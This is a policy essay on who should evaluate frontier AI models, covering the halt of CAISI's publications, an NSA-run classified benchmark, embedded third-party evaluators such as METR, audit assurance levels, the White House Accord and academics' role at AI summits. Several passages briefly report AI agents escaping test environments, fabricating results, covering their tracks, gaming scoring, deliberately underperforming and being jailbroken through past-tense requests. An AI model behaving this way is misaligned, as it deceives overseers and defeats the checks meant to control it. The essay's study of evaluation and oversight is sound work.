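A few weeks later CAISI's public work stopped. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article from June, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. Officials also told it to take down the May announcement. Asked about the dispute, a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

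The evidence for the instruction therefore comes from anonymous sources, but later events are consistent with it. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department demanding the reasons for the block (Khanna (2026)). In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not quite complete. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared on the AI Security Institute's website in late July, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has continued to issue guidance on running tests.

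CAISI lost two directors in the same period. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Stanciuc (2026) described Fall's departure as a resignation in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, while Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced him out. By November the head of NIST was running the centre, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

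These events matter to the argument from democracy because elected leaders who control the testers can also silence or replace them without explanation. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. That may be true, but it would not let anyone outside the government check the results. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Developers evidently valued a civilian tester they knew, perhaps because the alternative was an intelligence agency.

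### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for intercepting communications and protecting government secrets. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST's director is among the officials they consult, and the order does not mention CAISI.
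2. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
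4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft called for 90 days of access. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public release may come later.

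The deadline for the benchmark and the framework was 1 August. On 4 August, officials told a handful of companies at a briefing that the framework would stay private, although they also planned a public event to promote it, Semafor reported. Some in the industry complained that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the freedom of information law and in September obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), who saw the records, qualified the title of *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the words "very partly". In early November the government declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public still does not know what score makes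 a model "covered".

### Objections to the classified benchmark

Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentration of authority makes the results less credible because no outside expert can catch a mistake. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy and the office computers that blocked Mythos in Cooling Tower show how easily a cyber test can go wrong. Outsiders know about both problems only because UK AISI's methods were public.

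Hickok adds that academic researchers and smaller companies cannot find out how the agencies chose the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Drug and car regulators, by contrast, generally publish their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. This objection weakens the democratic case for government testing, which depends on legislators being able to find out what the testers did.

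A published list of attacks would help attackers, which justifies keeping the test tasks secret but not withholding everything else. UK AISI described its simulated network, reported how many attempts each model made and stated what the results could not show. The NSA could probably publish its scoring method and error rates without revealing any vulnerabilities.

Critics disagree about whether the system is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, the criteria are narrow, or 30 days is too short to find a problem. It also warns that storing sensitive model details on federal computers creates a target for hackers, which qualifies the claim that governments are the safest place for secrets. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute,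 worries that the system is too strong because even companies that decline to hand over a model cannot refuse the label, which rests on a benchmark they "can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

The order attaches no legal duty to the label, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that has seen this happen may feel it has to comply with a request from the NSA.

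### Federally funded research centres as assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to add outside expertise without making the benchmark public. The proposal names four candidates from the United States' federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profits run under long-term government contracts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. The other two belong to MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, both non-profits.

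The Defense Department would appoint qualified centres as third-party assessors between the developers and the agencies that make the decision. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. This division of labour comes from FedRAMP, the programme federal agencies use to approve cloud computing services. NIST would separately publish the qualifications a company needs to become a trusted partner, which the order does not specify.

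The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Adding an assessor would take money and time, and the whole access period is only 30 days. Mingyan Liu, who made the proposal, considers the cost manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

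That relationship is also the plan's main weakness. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose and pay the people who check its own agency's work. A centre could tell the NSA that a test was badly designed, but it might hesitate to do so repeatedly, and the public would not learn of the disagreement. The universities would also have a smaller role than their names suggest. The assessors would be cleared employees of the research centres, and a computer scientist elsewhere at MIT would have no more access to the benchmark than anyone else.

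## The case for specialised third-party evaluators

Outsiders can also examine a developer's confidential information if the developer gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from the non-profit METR laptops, an office and the internal tools its own staff use. It also encouraged employees to share information with the researchers as openly as with colleagues, and compared the researchers to the supervisors who work permanently inside large banks, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Supporters of this approach see testing as a full-time profession. They want specialised organisations such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, or commercial audit firms, to do it with deep access to developers, and academics to play a supporting role.

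### What deep access can reveal

METR has already found things that outsiders would have struggled to find. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Risk Report on the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment, fabricating results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A professor with an ordinary account could not have examined these internal models, and no single developer could have compared itself with the other three.

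In November METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not easily have tested this, because METR also had a private version and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

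Elbadil reported that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

### Why not universities?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for private auditors. They compare private auditors with governments, but not with universities, where many of them work. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to adapt as quickly as the companies do. They also want to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution.

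Doubts about university groups come mostly from what the job demands. A thorough audit takes months of continuous work, and few professors can spare the time. It needs people who can interview managers, read security records and attack a model's safeguards, but a typical research group has one professor and a few doctoral students trained in the same field. It also gives the team access to trade secrets and unreleased models. Universities value open publication and their students come and go, so a developer may reasonably fear leaks.

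These worries apply more to ordinary university departments than to bodies such as the secure research centres that MIT and Carnegie Mellon already run for the Defense Department. Specialist evaluators can be short of staff too. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and recommends treating the arrangement as a pilot, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

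Supporters would still have academics research new auditing methods and do specialist jobs within larger audits. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for skills it lacks, so a virologist might write the questions about pathogens while the lead auditor kept authority over the test's framework. Academics would also remain outside critics. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

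### The frontier AI audit

Miles Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing. In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

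Unlike a test such as Zero Energy, the audit would examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot and also an internal research model with far wider permissions. It might relax a filter or add a new tool after the test. Or it might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such misjudgements "abstraction errors". To avoid them, auditors would also look at how the company uses its computing hardware, how it makes safety decisions, and who makes them.

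Few audits can check all of this, so the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much to trust a conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Some errors in one system, with heavy reliance on the company's statements |
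| 2: moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | More about the company as a whole, but deliberate deception could still escape notice |
| 3: high | Several years | All models' internal workings, with more continuous monitoring and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
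| 4: very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance in full | No significant deception, with enough confidence to support a treaty |

At level 2, for example, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff had conducted them as described. They would look for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they audited was the one customers use.

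Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the most advanced developers soon. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. METR's embedded team now seems to have much of the access that level 2 requires, but a review of one section of one report covers far less than an audit of the company would.

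The levels would fix a real problem, because readers of an evaluation seldom know how much the testers were allowed to see. But many of the paper's authors work for AVERI, METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and other organisations that stand to gain from more auditing. Their closest precedent, financial auditing, also has a mixed record. Accountants routinely examine confidential records, yet Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Aware of this history, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

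### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 is more modest than the auditing paper because it sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1's first author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, AVERI and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The Princeton group's membership shows that academics and third-party evaluators overlap.

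Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions on access, resources and analytic freedom, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes those on control and conflicts of interest:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can study its internal workings.
- **Resources.** They have enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough.
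- **Analytic freedom.** They decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and the developer has no organisational or financial control over them.
- **Disclosure.** They explain their methods and declare potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a rival developer holds in their organisation. A checklist goes with the report.

These conditions let the evaluator make most of the design decisions, but the developer still controls the model. As Adan and colleagues point out, AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to carry out an assessment. It can show that a developer gave an evaluator too little time, but it cannot help a university group that no developer will give access to.

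The Forum points to three early adopters. Transluce used the standard to evaluate models' behaviour around mental health, METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio has included it in its principles. All three are founding members, so their adoption is weak evidence of wider acceptance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions, which is stronger evidence.

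Bak-Coleman objects that the disclosure rules are looser than those of scientific journals. On the checklist, evaluators state whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can answer no. METR answered no in its assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

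The rule on control also has a gap, because it covers the developer under test but not its rivals. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

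The Forum could close both gaps by borrowing rules from medicine and science. Bak-Coleman also gives the example of an evaluator who softens a report for fear of not being invited back, which would be much harder to deal with.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

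1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other three layers.

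Trump called the accord "morally binding". It imposes no legal duty or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards for them to check.

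The companies have most of the power to set the auditors' criteria. The accord does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test, but it commits the companies to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Scientists have no stated part in this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also does not list them among the groups that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force will work with, which are consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. A university could qualify as an "external auditor or evaluator", but the four-week deadline leaves very little time to negotiate a contract and hire staff, which favours organisations that already do this work.

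The accord's auditor also has a narrower job than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. It assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which even a weak control can do. The January paper proposes that auditors also judge the company against outside standards and choose their own measures.

### Who would license the auditors

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed giving the government more control. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months. Independent verification organisations, licensed through the Department of Commerce, would check that the developers were reducing catastrophic risks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An earlier House discussion draft would have made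 CAISI the main licensing body.

Some states have already passed laws on third-party evaluation. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual third-party audit. California will designate verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but will not require anyone to use them.

Demis Hassabis's proposal, also from July 2026, would rely more on the industry. It is modelled on the American brokers' self-regulatory body, which can inspect, fine or expel its members under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI would both write the standards and enforce them. Combining these roles could help it update its tests quickly, but it would be judging its own members. The FRONTIER Act would separate the roles and have the government license several verifiers. The risk is that verifiers would compete for business by being lenient. Brundage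 and colleagues share this concern and call for terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Neither plan puts scientists in charge, though they could have some influence on the criteria. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the American bills acknowledge that settled standards are lacking and so draw on existing guidance, some of it from academic authorities.

Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to look beyond catastrophic risks and to consider how a model is used as well as the model itself. The same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use needs outside verification. They would limit each finding to a particular version and use, and have lawmakers decide which risks call for regulation. Verifying this wider range of risks and uses would require many more evaluators who know about hiring, medicine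 or education, and universities have more of those people than METR does.

### Immature tests and effective altruist money

Critics doubt both the evaluators' science and their neutrality. Evaluators concede much of the first criticism. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. More access does not solve this problem, because an embedded team can still run a badly designed test on a better model. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests the same.

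The objection is strong against anyone who would certify a model as safe, but weaker against much of what METR does with its access. When METR documents an agent breaking out of a test environment, it is reporting something that happened, so the finding does not depend on how well a benchmark predicts future behaviour. Specialists could investigate incidents now while academics work on better tests.

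The second criticism is that some third-party evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September 2026 that evaluators had come under attack for these ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced links among AI companies, the movement's charities and the Forum, which now has twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a philanthropic organisation linked to the movement before co-founding Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil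 companies had similar ties to the groups that inspected them.

These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. A donor who fears catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, while a donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones. METR's November review does not clearly show either bias, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed about the threshold. But one review cannot settle whether the ties bias evaluators, and Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public can trust the arrangement. Giving the work to universities would not necessarily solve the problem, because Bak-Coleman's list of organisations with effective altruist funding includes a research centre at Georgetown University.

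The Forum partly addresses this in its open letter, where it asks companies to admit several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them report where they disagree. This would help if some of the evaluators came from outside the movement and did not depend on its donors.

### Developers' bargaining power

Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time or invite someone else. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have given evaluators very little time and limited their access to information about models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members room to decide when that is.

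The imbalance may also affect what employees tell evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was close to signing contracts with outside assessors. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make it harder for evaluators to learn from candid conversations with staff.

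Evaluators have proposed contract terms to protect themselves. The terms in the Forum's letter include access equal to that of highly privileged employees, prompt communication with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Only time-limited redactions would be allowed, for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. METR has obtained some of these terms from Anthropic, probably because the company wanted a well-known evaluator to vouch for its openness. A small university group without that reputation would have less bargaining power.

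Contracts still depend on the developer's willingness to sign them. A law like the FRONTIER Act would put developers that refuse at a disadvantage, which no agreement between METR and Anthropic can do. Such a law would do less to shift the balance of power if developers could still choose their own verifiers and switch after a bad result.

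## What the AI summits have asked of scientists

Governments have held four international summits on AI since 2023, and the first produced the boldest official statement about who should design safety tests. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, chaired a discussion of what scientists should do about AI's risks. The group concluded that scientists' role is "to design the tests to demonstrate safety for policymakers", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the discussion chairs. The next day, world leaders and AI companies agreed on a testing plan that did not give universities that role.

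### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. Some academics gave their views beforehand at events hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. The British Academy held its private roundtable on AI for the public good three weeks before the summit, and the results were meant to inform the planning.

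On the first day, academics joined eight roundtables, and people from academic institutions chaired two. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the one on unpredictable jumps in AI's abilities. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute led the one on harms to society, which called for evaluations that include social measures and follow whole workflows instead of fixed sets of questions. McLean's group also wanted social scientists to take part and companies to remain responsible for proving their products safe.

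A roundtable chaired by Michelle Donelan, then the British science secretary, concluded instead that standardised benchmarks should come from "trusted external third parties", such as the new British and American government institutes. The two conclusions are compatible if the institutes hire or commission scientists to design the benchmarks, but the scientists would then be working to a government's priorities. Neither conclusion was binding, since the British government published the summaries as a record of discussion and not as policy.

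On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed a safety testing plan with ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out who would do what. Developers would devise and run their own safety tests. Governments would make sure that outside evaluations took place before and after release, build up their own testing staff, and work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. They would also work with the private sector and "other relevant sectors", but the plan does not mention universities by name.

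People from civil society attended the second-day talks, but only the countries and companies agreed to the plan. The plan does not credit any researcher with drafting it. British ministers also chaired all three roundtables for which the UK government published summaries that day. The governments promised research collaboration and wanted to advance the science of evaluation, so scientists could still expect work from the plan, but they had no assurance that they would have authority over design.

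Participants left several more demanding ideas for later summits, including presuming that certain models are dangerous until someone proves them safe, and having governments set limits on how often a model may fail, measured in a way that others can reproduce. Either would have made the quality of the tests matter far more. An Oxford academic quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) thought Bletchley was a good start but wanted a broader conversation that was not "captured by the existing tech giants".

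### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit. On the first day, leaders met online, and selected industry representatives joined them to present the safety measures they had taken, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* lists academics in a session with ministers on the second day.

The governments behind the Bletchley testing plan went further in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They recognised the need for interdisciplinary, reproducible evidence and said they might share or jointly create evaluations, data sets and scoring criteria. They also said they aimed to form an international network, which has since run joint tests. Its members are governments, so university scientists take part only through a government institute.

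In Seoul, sixteen AI developers separately promised to publish frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks, usually with capability thresholds and planned responses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that the frameworks differ in how they define the thresholds, how often the company tests and whether the most serious response is to pause development or delete the model. The companies therefore still decided which results should change a release.

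### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

On 6 and 7 February 2025, days before leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris hosted a conference on AI, science and society, chaired by professors Michael Jordan and Eric Moulines. The institute's *AI Action Summit Conference* describes the event as "a key part" of the summit. Its stated aim was to encourage dialogue between disciplines, which is worthwhile but far removed from drafting tests.

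India's government also held a research symposium in February 2026, the day before the main summit meetings in New Delhi, where academics and other researchers could present their work. It was intended to turn research into practical results, according to the India-AI Mission's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)*. IANS's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that the symposium received more than 250 submissions from India and abroad, and that the organisers set aside 30 poster places for work from the Global South. The researchers chose their own subjects, so they had more freedom than they would have had on a government panel, but less influence over any particular decision.

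Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its government has given an unusually prominent role to a scientist, Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who directed the CERN laboratory from 2016 to 2025. She will help shape the summit's strategy and scientific focus and encourage initiatives that might come out of it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and announces preparatory events open to researchers, but does not mention testing. The summit will run alongside PAIRS, a research symposium on public participation in AI, and the United Nations' AI for Good meeting, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

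### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting job the summits gave scientists is to review the evidence. At Bletchley, the countries agreed to support an international report on what the most capable AI models can do and what risks they pose. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that the report would summarise existing research without producing new material, and would make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

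Within those limits, the scientists have a great deal of control. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Bengio appointed the writers and had the final decision on the report's scope and wording. Countries nominated an expert panel, which commented on drafts. If its members could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still objected could ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix. A UK government press release overstated the Bletchley countries' power when it promised that they would "all have a hand in its writing".

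This arrangement gives scientists more control than the IPCC's authors have over their summary for policymakers. It also matters because most members of the country panel are not academics. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* names 31 people, only four of whom have the title of professor or academic. Most of the others are officials, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony.

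The second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team, led by Bengio, jointly had full discretion over the content. More than 100 experts contributed. The writers include Rishi Bommasani, who wants the NeurIPS conference to lead on evaluation, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, whose main work is testing models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept. Twenty-nine countries nominated panel members. The United States, where most leading developers are based, was not one of them, though it still had a nominee in July 2025.

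Britain still plays a large part in running the project. UK AISI supplied nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition, and Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio is affiliated with, supplied the other five. Under the original rules, the secretariat helps recruit writers and coordinates edits after the panel has commented. Staff of a testing body therefore help produce a review of that body's own field. Bengio's authority over the text is a reasonable safeguard against interference. The arrangement was also supposed to be temporary. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the UK agreed to provide the secretariat until the countries found a long-term international home.

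### What the 2026 edition concludes about evaluation

Bengio and colleagues are pessimistic about current tests. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

Many benchmarks have poor construct validity. For example, a model may use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly without being able to solve the problem, which makes it look more capable than it is.

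Even a sound benchmark can miss errors that a model makes in use. In one study cited in the report, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks.

Testers also cannot anticipate everything. Researchers have got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The results of red teaming depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

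Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release became harder over the previous year. UK AISI later found cheating in its cyber evaluations, which suggests their concern was justified.

The report also notes that no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A government could read this as an argument for a regulator, and a university as an argument for research funding, but the report recommends neither. It reviews evidence and does not set standards, so it contains no required test protocol or passing score. It can still affect tests indirectly, since the governments that met in Seoul said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies.

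The 2026 edition covers work published before December 2025, so it does not include Claude Mythos Preview or the tests that followed. Its estimate that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks of about half an hour was soon out of date, though its criticisms of test design are less dated.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, with a wider subject and a different selection process. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their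 countries, according to the UN's head (Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*).

The choice of members for the UN's scientific panel on AI was still political. When the General Assembly appointed them, one delegate raised a possible conflict of interest, and Mexico's representative regretted that someone had asked for a vote on the list, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* calls for publishing each member's financial and professional interests in detail, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

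The panel's job is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and it issued a preliminary one in July 2026. It can also write shorter briefs on particular themes, and its work will feed into a UN review of digital policy in 2027, according to the United Nations. Its mandate is broad enough for it to examine whether safety tests are any good, but it doesn't produce tests or standards. Bengio's team limited its 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced models, partly to avoid duplicating the panel, so the report that began at Bletchley is likely to remain the more detailed review of evaluation for now.

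### Have academics been pushed aside?

Nimalan Nadesalingam, an associate professor who studies how organisations adopt AI, thinks universities have lost the place they had at Bletchley. He points out in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that no summit since has had "Safety" in its title. He says around 150 academics attended the New Delhi summit, compared with many hundreds of people from industry. He adds that Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, held a roundtable with chief executives, but that nobody arranged an equivalent for universities.

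He gives no source for the attendance figures, and it is unclear whether they include the research symposium. Even if the figure of 150 academics is right, it supports only the narrower claim that academics made up a smaller share of a much bigger crowd. Bletchley, the first summit, had about 150 participants of every kind, so New Delhi would have had far more academics.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) include official lists that allow a firmer comparison for the first two summits.

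| Organisations listed | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Universities or parts of universities, within that group | 17 | 2 |
| Industry | 40 | 18 |

Industry's numbers fell by about half, while the academic and civil society group shrank by four-fifths. Universities and their departments fell from about 20 per cent of the non-governmental organisations to 7 per cent, not counting international bodies such as the UN. The lists count organisations, not people, and the categories are loose. For example, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is in the academic group for Bletchley and the industry group for Seoul. But these limitations can't explain such a large drop, which supports Nadesalingam on the direction of change. The drop happened within seven months, well before the summits came to resemble the trade fair he describes in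 New Delhi.

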